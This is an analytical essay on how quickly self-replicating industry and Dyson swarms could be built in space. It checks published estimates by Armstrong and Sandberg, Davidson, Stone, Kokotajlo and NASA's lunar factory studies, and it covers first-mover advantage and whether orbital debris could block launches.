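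Shulman and Forethought argue that launch costs will keep falling until robotic spacecraft can harvest resources at a profit. Materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant on asteroids, moons and other planets, and nearly all the Sun's light misses Earth. They put Earth's share of that light at two-billionths, which is about four times too high. They conclude that if growth continues, industry in space could become far larger than industry on Earth.

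MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned about who would own space resources. They compare space with Russia's expansion from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900, partly thanks to better weapons. Russia has stayed powerful since then largely because it kept the land. This is good evidence that a temporary technological lead can turn into lasting ownership, but it is weak evidence about speed, since the expansion took three and a half centuries. They want rules on claiming space resources in place before anyone can seize them this way.

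They also think that settling other stars could follow soon after the first industry in space. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. This minimum includes only the probes' kinetic energy, leaving out the launch machinery and whatever would slow the probes down at their destination.

### Davidson on unclaimed resources

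In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He calls the article speculative. His main argument is that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy pulls away from the rest. Other countries could respond by trading with each other, so the leader would need more than half of world output. They could also copy its technology, and Davidson is unsure whether the leader could stop them. Taking unclaimed resources, especially sunlight in space, is a separate route to dominance.

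Davidson writes that about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so harnessing all the Sun's energy could raise economic output a billionfold, or by 30 doublings, if raw materials are not a bottleneck. This estimate also assumes that output rises in proportion to energy and that Earth's economy already uses all the sunlight the planet receives.

His condition about raw materials is demanding. Collectors that caught all the Sun's light at Earth's distance would cover 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, their mass would be over a hundred times that of the asteroid belt. Builders would have to make them much thinner, use material from a planet, or place them closer to the Sun, where a smaller area catches the same light.

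Davidson draws two conclusions, which rest on different assumptions. One is that space resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given a country 90% of world output. Eventually it approaches the limits of technology and stops growing, while the others catch up by copying. But if countries have meanwhile divided the solar system in proportion to their output, the leader owns 90% of it, and copying no longer closes the gap. The leader has to keep its share, but it needs no special advantage in space.

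The other conclusion is that a country could enlarge its lead, but only by taking more than its share. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could get over 90% of the solar system's resources. Rivals who expected this would want to prevent it. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or it might benefit from arriving first.

To estimate the value of arriving first, suppose the leader and the rest of the world start space industries in proportion to their output, 60 to 40. Suppose also that both industries grow at the same rate, that the leader starts a year earlier, and that each side ends up with resources in proportion to the size of its industry.

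| Doubling time in space | Leader's final share |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 68% |
| 1 year | 75% |
| 6 months | 86% |
| 3 months | 96% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

A share of 90% requires a head start of 2.6 doublings. Davidson's open question therefore depends heavily on how fast industry could grow in space, which he doesn't estimate. For Earth, he bet against monthly doublings right after AGI, then added a note that very fast growth looked more plausible after AI had greatly improved its own software. He also sets aside military intervention. Rivals would have the strongest reason to intervene when doublings were short, because they would then lose nearly everything from even a small delay.

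### The missing model of the move

Neither Shulman nor Davidson models how industry would get into space. Their arguments leave out launch capacity, the cost of producing anything away from Earth and how long the move would take. The billionfold figure refers to the amount of energy in space, and the doubling times come from chips, factories and organisms on Earth.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what they leave out. Suppose companies launched enough solar panels from Earth to produce 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, the power at which waste heat on the ground would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight. If the panels were 20% efficient and had a mass of one kilogram per square metre, they would produce about 270 watts per kilogram and weigh 4.4 billion tonnes in total.

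Launching them takes relatively little energy. According to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), reaching low Earth orbit takes at least 32 megajoules per kilogram, which such a panel would generate in 33 hours. Even if rockets used 30 times the minimum, the panel would generate that much energy in six weeks.

Launch capacity falls much further short of what the move would need. Rockets carried about 2,000 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2024, and at that rate launching the panels would take about two million years. At $1,000 a kilogram, it would cost over $4 quadrillion. If payload grew by 30% a year, roughly the recent growth in launches, it would take about 56 years to reach 4.4 billion tonnes a year. An automated economy could build rockets much faster than that, but neither argument includes an estimate of how much faster.

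The alternative is to launch a seed, a small set of equipment that builds the rest from lunar or asteroid material. Launch capacity would then matter much less. The time required would depend on how much of its own equipment the seed could make and how quickly it could copy itself.

### Whether debris could block the way

Everything that leaves Earth has to pass through the debris around it. If the debris became impassable, growth would stay on Earth, or whoever had already left would have space to themselves. Forethought examined both possibilities in December 2025, in a note it describes as rough.

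About 100 million fragments between a millimetre and a centimetre across orbit Earth. They are too small to track but large enough to destroy a spacecraft. The expected number of fatal collisions during a launch is the rate of dangerous impacts per square metre per second, multiplied by the rocket's area and its time in the debris zone:

10⁻¹¹ × 100 m² × 500 s = 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is low because a departing rocket crosses the zone in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years.

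Debris could increase greatly through Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. In the note's simplest model, the number of objects N changes each year by

L − λN + βN²

where L is the number of objects launched, λ the share that leave orbit, and β a measure of how often objects collide. The last term contains N² because a collision needs two objects. The number can settle at a stable level only if L is no more than λ² / 4β. With λ at 0.05 and β at 10⁻⁶, that allows 625 new objects a year, and the world launched about 3,000 in 2024. If 12% left orbit each year instead of 5%, the limit would be 3,600.

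An industrial explosion could exceed either limit many times over. The note's author thinks a chain reaction is more likely than not within ten years of such an explosion, unless operators follow disposal rules and get much better at avoiding or removing debris.

Rockets could still leave Earth even in a very pessimistic case where the collision risk is 500,000 times as high as today. Each launch would suffer 0.25 fatal collisions on average, so its chance of getting through would be e^−0.25, or 78%. Operators would need about 28% more launches for the same number of successes. Satellites would face fatal collisions at a rate of about a hundred each per year.

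Deliberate debris is the greater worry. Someone who already had a self-sustaining base in space could fill low orbit with millimetre-sized pellets to keep everyone else out. In the note's worst case, each kilogram of pellets adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ expected collisions per launch. At ten expected collisions per launch, it would take about 15,000 launches of unprotected rockets to have an even chance of one success, and at a hundred, success would be practically impossible.

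The note gives the required mass as 6,000 tonnes for ten collisions and 60,000 for a hundred, but it makes a tenfold error in converting from kilograms. The correct figures are about 58,000 and 580,000 tonnes. The smaller amount would take nearly 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship, at 150 tonnes each, instead of the 40 in the note. Launching it would cost $58 billion at $1,000 a kilogram, or a little over $1 billion if launch prices fell to 2% of that level, as the note projects over 15 years. A blockade would therefore be ten times harder than the note suggests, though an economy that had doubled several times could still afford one.

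Shielding would probably protect rockets from an attacker's fragments. Spacecraft such as the International Space Station carry Whipple shields, in which a thin outer sheet shatters a fast fragment and a wall behind it absorbs the spray. Stopping a two-gram fragment at 10 kilometres per second would take an inner wall of about 0.66 centimetres of aluminium, and rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick. If the attacker found a material that didn't shatter, the wall would need to be 4.6 centimetres thick. That would add as much as 75 tonnes to a Falcon 9 rocket, whose two stages weigh about 30 tonnes empty. The added weight would be proportionally smaller for larger rockets because they have less surface for their volume.

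Shields that stopped 99% of the fragments would reduce the expected collisions per launch from a hundred to one, so more than a third of launches would succeed. The attacker would also need many launches in a short time, which other countries would notice and could try to stop. In the LessWrong discussion *could space debris block access to outer space*, the note's author wrote that the problem was much less important for long-term strategy than it first appeared.

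The analysis covers only debris. A country that wanted to keep others on Earth could also sabotage their launch sites or shoot down their rockets during ascent, and Forethought acknowledges these methods could be far more effective.

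## Estimates of how long a Dyson swarm would take to build

Most of the recent estimates of how long a Dyson swarm would take to build draw on one calculation. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, which makes the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. Launching probes at every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. To show that this energy could be collected, they proposed dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, which would power further dismantling.

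They call their method exploratory engineering, which means looking for designs that known physics permits and that future engineers could plausibly achieve. They assume that machines could do any task people can do, and cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Their estimate of about 31 years starts from an unspecified date, since they expect AI and self-replicating machines only at some point in "the next few millennia".

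### The Mercury loop

The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers that throw material into space. Factories turn the material into collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury, so more material can leave. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power
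- a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into reprocessing or is lost
- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- five years pass between mining the material and having a collector at work.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would cover 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Spreading half of Mercury's mass over that area gives 3.9 kilograms per square metre, about the mass of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

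They show the results as graphs, but we can write the loop as an equation. A square metre of collector catches about 9,100 watts and delivers 3,000, of which 300 lift material. Another square metre requires 7.8 kilograms of Mercury, since half goes to waste, and lifting it takes 71 megajoules. At 300 watts, that is 2.7 days' work. Each square metre therefore lifts enough material for 135 more in a year, and these start work five years later:

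dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

Here A is the collector area and t is the time in years. After the first few cycles, the area grows at a steady rate g that satisfies g × e^(5g) = 135, an equation of the same form as Binder's formula for lags. The solution is g = 0.98, so the area doubles every eight and a half months.

Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes 55 doublings. This equation gives a mining time of about 35 years, while Armstrong and Sandberg get 31 years and 85 days. Replacing 135 with 270 would make the two figures agree, so a factor of two in the inputs changes the result by only about four years. In both versions, nearly all the mass leaves Mercury in the last four years. The final collectors start work five years after the mining ends, which brings the published total to 36 years.

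The swarm grows much faster than doubling every five years because each collector lifts material for hundreds of others during the five-year lag. Later writers have often mistaken this lag for the doubling time, which would allow only seven doublings in 36 years, enough to enlarge the first square kilometre about 150 times. The result still depends heavily on the lag.

| Lag | Doubling time | Years until the swarm is complete |
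|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 41 |
| 1 year | 2.3 months | 11 |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 |
| 1 month | 12 days | 2 |

Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious figure, much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. They did not derive it from the steps of making a collector.

### The missing mines and factories

The loop includes energy for refining, but only as a single figure. Nine-tenths of the power goes to reprocessing and losses, or about 160 megajoules per kilogram of usable material, compared with about 13 to make a kilogram of steel on Earth. But mines, smelters and mass drivers have no mass in the loop and take no time to build, so mining keeps up with the power supply however fast it grows.

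A rough calculation suggests that this omission is serious. A commenter on Forethought's post about the industrial explosion estimated that industrial equipment handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram and takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram to build. At those rates, using the 3,000 watts from one square metre of collector would require 300 to 3,000 kilograms of equipment on Mercury, compared with 4 kilograms for the collector itself. Building that equipment would take all of the collector's power for between four months and three years, instead of a tenth of it for 2.7 days.

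With those times in the equation and the same five-year lag, the doubling time rises to 1.7 to 4.6 years, and the swarm takes about 100 to 260 years. With a one-year lag, it takes 36 to 156 years. These figures are crude, because mass drivers may handle far more power per kilogram than a steel mill does. Still, the equipment could easily affect the build time more than the collectors do, and a result of 31 years depends on the equipment adding almost nothing to the doubling time.

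The loop is also pessimistic because every new collector has to go into orbit. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of the plan, points out that panels on Mercury's surface could supply a lot of power before anyone launched anything. The sunlit side receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about as much as Earth. (The critique's figure is 26 times too low.) Builders who covered the surface first could skip the wait for orbital placement during roughly the first 24 doublings.

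### Heat on Mercury

By the end of construction, the collectors would send a third of the Sun's output to Mercury. A critic in an online discussion argued that this would break the second law of thermodynamics, since no arrangement of mirrors can make a target hotter than the Sun's surface. Sandberg replied that the collectors would first convert the light into electricity or microwaves. That answers the objection, because the conversion releases waste heat at the collectors, but it doesn't explain how Mercury would get rid of the heat produced on its surface.

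*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if Mercury absorbed all the Sun's power, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate that much away. Iron and silicate rock melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000.

Keeping the surface below a given temperature limits the power miners can use, and so sets a minimum time for lifting the whole planet. The critique assumes half the power becomes heat. In the original loop, up to nine-tenths would become heat if all the reprocessing took place on Mercury.

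| Highest surface temperature | Years to lift Mercury, half the power lost as heat | Years to lift Mercury, nine-tenths lost as heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 K | 850 | 7,600 |
| 3,000 K | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | 53 | 480 |

At 2,000 kelvin, Mercury would radiate 6.7 × 10¹⁹ watts, over three million times present human energy use. The loop would reach this limit after about 34 of its 55 doublings.

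The critique considers several ways around the problem. Orbiting scoops could catch rocks thrown a few hundred metres up, so that much of the heat would end up in the scoops instead of the planet. Sunlight shining on one side of Mercury could spin it until its equator reached escape velocity, but this would take 11 years at the Sun's full output, and the builders would not have that much power until the swarm was finished.

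### Lighter collectors and asteroids

A better solution is to use less of Mercury, or none. In the same online discussion, Sandberg wrote that he had come to prefer collectors made of very thin foil, which need orders of magnitude less material. "Mercury is safe," he wrote, because the largest asteroids would provide enough material.

A Dyson swarm could need much less material than Armstrong and Sandberg assumed. They described the most likely collector as an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. Without the struts, the film would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, 500 times less than their average for the swarm. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of film, about a third of the mass of Ceres. Sandberg had in mind an even lighter design, the statite, which hovers because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's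 gravity. A perfectly reflecting statite can weigh at most 1.5 grams per square metre.

Thin collectors also nearly remove the heat problem. If half the material still went to waste, miners would have to lift only 0.2% of Mercury. Lifting that much at 2,000 kelvin, with half the power lost as heat, would take about three years instead of 850. The total time falls by less because growth is exponential. In the equation above, making collectors 500 times lighter shortens the project from 41 years to about 20, with the same five-year lag.

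Asteroids have weak gravity and are far apart, so mines there could shed heat more easily. However, sunlight in the main belt is about one-fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, and finished collectors would have to travel toward the Sun. Jordan Stone, a space governance researcher who has worked with Forethought, suggests that the supply of a rare material, such as argon for ion thrusters or a material used in the onboard computers, might limit how fast the swarm could be built.

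Argon would be a problem if every collector needed it as propellant. Spiralling inward from Ceres to Mercury's orbit requires a change in speed of about 30 kilometres per second. A thruster with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second would use 1.7 kilograms of argon for each kilogram of collector. Moving the whole swarm would take more than 8,000 times the argon in Earth's atmosphere. Collectors this thin could instead steer as solar sails. Computers are harder to assess because nobody has specified what computing each collector would need.

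Building the swarm closer to the Sun could also save material. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) places its swarm at ten solar radii, where a sphere around the Sun has about one-seventieth of the area it has at Mercury's distance. A flat black collector there would reach about 1,500 kelvin. The paper uses the same Mercury feedback loop and estimates that construction would take decades. It adds that a large swarm may be impossible to maintain for very long, because collectors need constant guidance to prevent a cascade of collisions.

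Sandberg's biggest remaining concern was scheduling, meaning how many of each kind of machine to build at each moment. Binder's transition model handles this problem for the American economy. Nobody has published an equivalent for Mercury or the asteroids.

### Why other estimates range from decades to millennia

*IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), which reports a search for alien swarms, says construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. One reason for the difference is the choice of planet. The paper cites an energy requirement equal to 800 years of the Sun's output, roughly enough to pull Jupiter apart. Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the minimum needed to pull it apart, equals only 78 minutes of solar output.

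*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building collectors on Mars. It allows four years to set up the first equipment and estimates about fifty years between the first launch and supplying Earth's 2019 power consumption, with construction starting in the late 2030s and enough power by 2090. The timescale is similar to that of the Mercury estimate, but the target is only 18 terawatts, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. A swarm of that size would have to double 44 more times to be complete.

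### Stone's range of 20 to 60 years

In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stone estimated that construction could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. He expected a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years to build. He considered asteroids a more plausible source of material than Mercury.

When a reader asked where the range came from, Stone said he had rebuilt the 2013 model and tried asteroids, orbits closer to the Sun, refining costs and different construction times. He had not published this version, so nobody else can check which inputs produce 20 years and which produce 60. He said he held it back partly because it was unfinished and partly because he worried about the consequences of showing that swarms are easier to build than people think. He agreed that the post did not justify the range and that readers should treat it as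 a subjective opinion.

Stone also wrote that 0.1% of a swarm would produce 700 million times as much energy as Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is about 19 billion times present human energy use but only 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the collectors were one-third efficient, they would produce 6.4 billion times present human energy use. Stone's figure matches none of these ratios, but he is right that a tiny part of a swarm would produce far more energy than today's economy uses.

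His related claim about timing is better supported. He says that by the time a builder has 0.1% of a swarm, at least 80% of the construction time has passed. Going from 0.1% to the whole swarm takes ten doublings, so at a constant growth rate, 45 of the 55 doublings (82%) are already done.

### Kokotajlo's four years

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that 20 years was too cautious. He noted that Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a colony that starts with 10⁹ kilograms has to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, or about 47 doublings. A colony that doubled every month would take Mercury apart in about four years. He added that this ignores limits such as heat, which might not matter if the builders mined many cold asteroids instead.

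The arithmetic is correct, and the result doesn't depend much on the colony's starting size. Starting with a thousand tonnes instead of a million (10⁹ kilograms) would add ten doublings, or ten months at his pace. Launching a million tonnes would take about 6,700 Starship flights at 150 tonnes each, just to reach low Earth orbit.

The one-month doubling time matters far more, and the calculation assumes it. In an earlier discussion of the same paper, Kokotajlo supported the figure by noting that grass doubles in about a month and that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars each year. Both examples come from Earth, where grass has air, water and soil, and a car factory can buy steel and parts from thousands of suppliers. They give some reason to expect that very advanced industry could double in a month on Earth, but the calculation does not show that a colony on Mercury could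 do the same.

Given Mercury's actual mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, the colony needs 48 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take at other rates, most of which also come from Earth.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days | Binder's minimal solar power system, excluding other industry | 2 |
| 1 month | Kokotajlo's assumption | 4 |
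| 8.5 months | The 2013 Mercury loop | 34 |
| 1.2 years | Binder's economy with present methods and fossil fuels | 58 |
| 1.7 years | The same economy without fossil fuels | 82 |

Kurzgesagt, a science video channel, similarly assumes that collectors take a month to build, and estimates that a swarm could be finished within a decade, after about 60 doublings. Forethought's article on one country outgrowing the world also considers monthly doublings, but only as the rate a company would need to overtake everyone else. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion of physical capital into $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. Davidson bet against growth that fast immediately after AGI, and the four-year estimate for Mercury needs 47 monthly doublings in a row.

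### Whether the first builder would keep its lead

Stone's main concern is that the first country or company to start a swarm could control the solar system. In his model, the first builder's collectors cover about 80 times their initial area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first builder started with $500 million of equipment, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to match it, and might not be able to build and launch that much in time.

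This overstates the burden on rivals if Earth's economy is also growing quickly. An economy that doubles every year is 16 times larger after four years, so a cost 80 times as large is only five times as large relative to the economy. The advantage depends on industry growing faster in space than on Earth.

Kokotajlo objected to the whole framing because technology that allowed self-replicating industry in space would presumably allow it on Earth too, so everyone who had it would race to expand. A one-year delay would be decisive, as Stone says, which is why no one with the technology would wait a year. He compared such a delay to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

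Stone answered that rivals might put their resources elsewhere. A country that was behind on Earth could invest heavily in space, especially if it already had mines and factories there, while others concentrated on their own security and growth. It might also hide its intentions. Thin collectors are hard to see edge-on, and an asteroid company could say that it was building them only to power its mines. Stone thought there was about a 20% chance that anyone could do this, and then only for a short time.

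A commenter found the secrecy hard to believe because most of the technology doesn't exist. The groups studying how to use asteroid material or beam power through space work separately and are short of money. The commenter compared the gap between this research and a self-replicating industry in the asteroid belt to that between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. Closing it quickly would take a coordinated effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be conspicuous. Radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets also make permanent control by one builder less likely.

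This is a strong objection to a secret swarm started with present institutions. It is weaker against Stone's dates, which assume that advanced AI does much of the missing research. But rivals with similar AI could do the same research, which supports Kokotajlo's point that a long lead is unlikely.

Davidson questioned whether space would matter to the outcome. He had argued elsewhere that unclaimed resources could make an economic lead permanent, but in his reply to Stone he guessed that one country could grow enough on Earth to become dominant before expanding into space. He couldn't tell whether Stone had identified an advantage specific to space or was describing accelerating growth in general.

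Room for growth on Earth depends on the measure, since robot numbers can grow far more than total energy use before reaching the planet's limits. If military and economic strength follow total industrial capacity, the contest could still be undecided when growth on Earth slows. Stone estimated about a 70% chance that events on Earth settle who controls the long-term future, and about a 30% chance that the contest over the Sun's energy does.

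Stone describes one effect that exists only in space. A builder can place collectors closer to the Sun than a rival's and intercept its light first, which would push builders inward until their collectors overheated. But this favours whoever has the most heat-resistant design, and a latecomer could use it against the first builder.

In November, Davidson returned to the subject with Avi Parrack in *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast episode from Forethought (2026). Its outline lists four possible first-mover advantages: access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, experience with space robotics, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Material already in space matters most early on, when launch capacity is scarce. Later, a rival with its own seed could also use local material, and its disadvantage would depend on how many doublings later it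 started.

### How rarely anyone makes such estimates

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They are responding to predictions such as Ajeya Cotra's that an AI civilisation would probably have spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two. They think it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated its own research, but see much less support for the claim that a large number of excellent AI workers would lead to a Dyson swarm a few years later.

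Denain and Ho propose choosing one technology and defining it precisely, then stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Researchers would use these assumptions to estimate the time and resources needed, then vary them to see how the estimate changes. Denain and Ho think fruit flies are useful proof that physical things can double in days, but weak evidence about what AI could build.

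Build times are hard to estimate because nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. Denain and Ho answer that estimates for weaker systems would still help. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the human-level AIs probably couldn't, the disagreement would at least narrow to which further abilities are needed.

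Denain and Ho also defend exploratory engineering by citing its successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years in advance. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases to make their point, and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. Both successes were about whether a machine could work, which is easier to establish than how long a self-expanding industry would take to build one.

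Denain and Ho praise the 2013 Mercury calculation as a striking example of the method, but it contains no assumptions about the number or speed of AI workers. The only public work they can think of that combines such engineering with assumptions about AI is Binder's solar power system, which he designed for Earth.

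## Engineering studies of self-replicating industry on the Moon

Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury loop leaves out the mass and building time of mines, smelters and factories. Engineers designing lunar industry have to include both, because rockets must deliver the first machines. Their studies list what the machines weigh, how much power they need and how fast they work. These figures could be used to calculate a doubling time without data from Earth's economy, but the best-known study assumed its replication time instead of deriving it.

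### NASA's 100-tonne factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara worked out how a factory could build a copy of itself from lunar soil. Their design, in NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), starts with a 100-tonne seed that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots dig up the soil around the disc, and the factory separates it into minerals, extracts metals and other elements with acid, casts and cuts parts, and assembles them into more machines.

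| Subsystem | Task | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Shows robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into a foundation | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracts elements from soil | 15 to 76 |
| Fabrication | Makes parts | 0.1 to 20 |
| Assembly | Stores parts, builds and repairs machines | 6 to 7 |
| Computers | Control the factory | 2.2 |
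| Solar canopy | Supplies power | 22 |

The total is between 63 and 146 tonnes. The team settled on 100 partly because it very roughly estimated that four Apollo missions could have landed that much. Some equipment was also hard to shrink further. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne. The 63-tonne total is too optimistic because it allows 137 kilograms for fabrication, while *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix on the "Lunar Manufacturing Facility", puts the electronics plant alone at 7 tonnes.

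*LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, another appendix, estimates that solar cells above the factory floor supply about 150 watts per square metre. A disc with a radius of 60 metres therefore yields 1.7 megawatts, the figure the team adopted. The team's estimates of the factory's power needs range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, almost entirely because the power for chemical processing is uncertain. At the high end, the canopy would need nearly seven times the area. If its mass rose in proportion, it would reach about 150 tonnes, more than the mass of the whole seed.

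The team chose a replication time of one year in much the same way as it chose 100 tonnes, then sized the machines to make 100 tonnes of equipment in that time. The appendices check whether individual machines could work fast enough. If the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, the factory has about a million parts. A casting robot that makes moulds for 100 parts at a time would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or one mould every 30 seconds. The team considered this feasible because most parts are simple.

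That year counts only operating time. Night on the Moon lasts two weeks, and without energy storage the factory would be idle through it, so a working year takes two calendar years. If each copy has to be complete before it starts work, the number of factories doubles every two years. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the system grows continuously at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles in 1.4 years. NASA calculates that after 20 calendar years there would be 512 factories in the first case and about 12,400 in the second.

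These doubling times are close to Binder's 1.2 to 1.7 years for an economy on Earth. The agreement is poor evidence for either estimate, since the NASA team started by assuming a replication time.

Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a faster proposal from a workshop that year, a 37-tonne lunar installation that could make another mass driver, process plant and machine shop in 90 days. The estimate relies on earlier work showing that a chemical plant could process 40 times its own mass a year. In 90 days, the six-tonne plant would produce 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon. Producing 37 tonnes would therefore take nearly five months, even if all of it went into the new machines.

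### Closure and the parts that come from Earth

Closure is the share of its own parts, usually by mass, that an industrial system can make from local materials. NASA cites studies that estimate closure at 90 to 96% for space factories that make other products instead of copying themselves. The remaining parts, nicknamed "vitamin parts", are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

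A factory designed at MIT to build solar power satellites would turn 143,000 tonnes of lunar material and 4,900 tonnes of imports into 100,000 tonnes of products, according to L5 News' *Off Planet Industry*. Most of the imports are parts for klystrons, which generate microwaves, and for power converters. If all the imports ended up in the products, closure would be about 95%. But a power satellite contains a lot of simple structure, so a factory that had to copy its own machine tools and computers would probably have lower closure.

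Local chemistry affects how hard the last few percent are. For each element, the NASA team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of equipment:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the equipment, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that processing recovers, which the team assumed was 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the maria, the Moon's dark plains, so equipment that is half aluminium requires about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so equipment that is 1% copper requires about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram.

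The lunar factory avoids most of this problem by using only 18 elements and making its wires from aluminium. It could get all its materials from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of equipment, whereas the mix of 84 elements in American industry would take about 3,000. With either mix, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of equipment would supply over 90% of the materials. NASA concludes that importing the last 5 to 10% may be cheaper than extracting it.

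Even with the right elements, the factory might not be able to make all its parts. To prove that it could, engineers would have to list every part and show that the machines could make enough of each within a year. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that this analysis would take tens of thousands of hours, and instead argues that the machines could make all the common types, such as bolts, shafts and springs. The argument is weakest for electronics. A single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine now weighs more than the 100-tonne seed, although a lunar factory could run on older kinds of chip.

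### Metzger's generations of machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes building lunar industry in stages instead of landing a complete factory. Its spreadsheet model, which first appeared in a journal in 2012, starts with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself, including excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth. This equipment builds a cruder but larger set, which builds a better one, and so on.

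| Generation | What it can make | What still comes from Earth for the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Boxes of electronics, robots |
| 2 and 2.5 | Also plastics, rubber and simple electronic components | Most electronics, including all chips |
| 3 | Also circuit boards and more chemicals | Chips, robots' cameras and motors |
| 4 | Also advanced materials and lithography machines | A few percent of electronics |
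| 5 | Also chips and complete robots | About 1% of electronics or less |
| 6 | Everything | Nothing |

If the printers always run at full speed, rockets land a total of 41 tonnes, and the sixth generation has 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. If the printers run at half speed, rockets need to land only 12 tonnes over about 20 years. In that case, the industry stays at around 100 tonnes while it develops the ability to make electronics, and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

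In the faster case, generations are two years apart, so the six steps take 12 years. Growth from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes is a little over 12 doublings, or about one a year. This doubling time is a better check on the estimates for Earth than the NASA design because it comes from production rates, some of them based on machines tested on a Hawaiian volcano.

The printing rate, which matters more than any other rate, is still an assumption. Eight printers that each make 0.5 kilograms an hour, 70% of the time, produce about 25 tonnes a year. The second generation weighs 2.5 times as much as the first because its alloys are poor, so printing one set takes about nine months. Commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation could take ten years.

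Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each one also has to print its own replacement. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70% of the time, needs about six months to produce its own mass, though the paper gives three. Metzger and colleagues expect lunar factories to cast most parts in printed moulds, a method they think could easily produce 1 kilogram an hour.

The landed mass depends heavily on how fast the robots work. If they assemble machines at a third of the speed, it rises to about 83 tonnes, because Earth has to send more robots in the early generations. If they work three times as fast, it falls to 12 tonnes. Waiting six to eight years longer would also compensate for slow robots. Sunlight affects the final size of the industry even more. With power for 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth as large.

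### Borgue and Hein's probe

Low closure is a particular problem for small systems. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a 70-kilogram spacecraft that would copy itself from asteroid material. It would make 47 kilograms of each copy, mainly the mining and printing equipment. The other 23 kilograms would come from Earth, including chips, sensors, radios, wiring, lasers and solar cells. Closure is therefore 67%, which they round to 70%.

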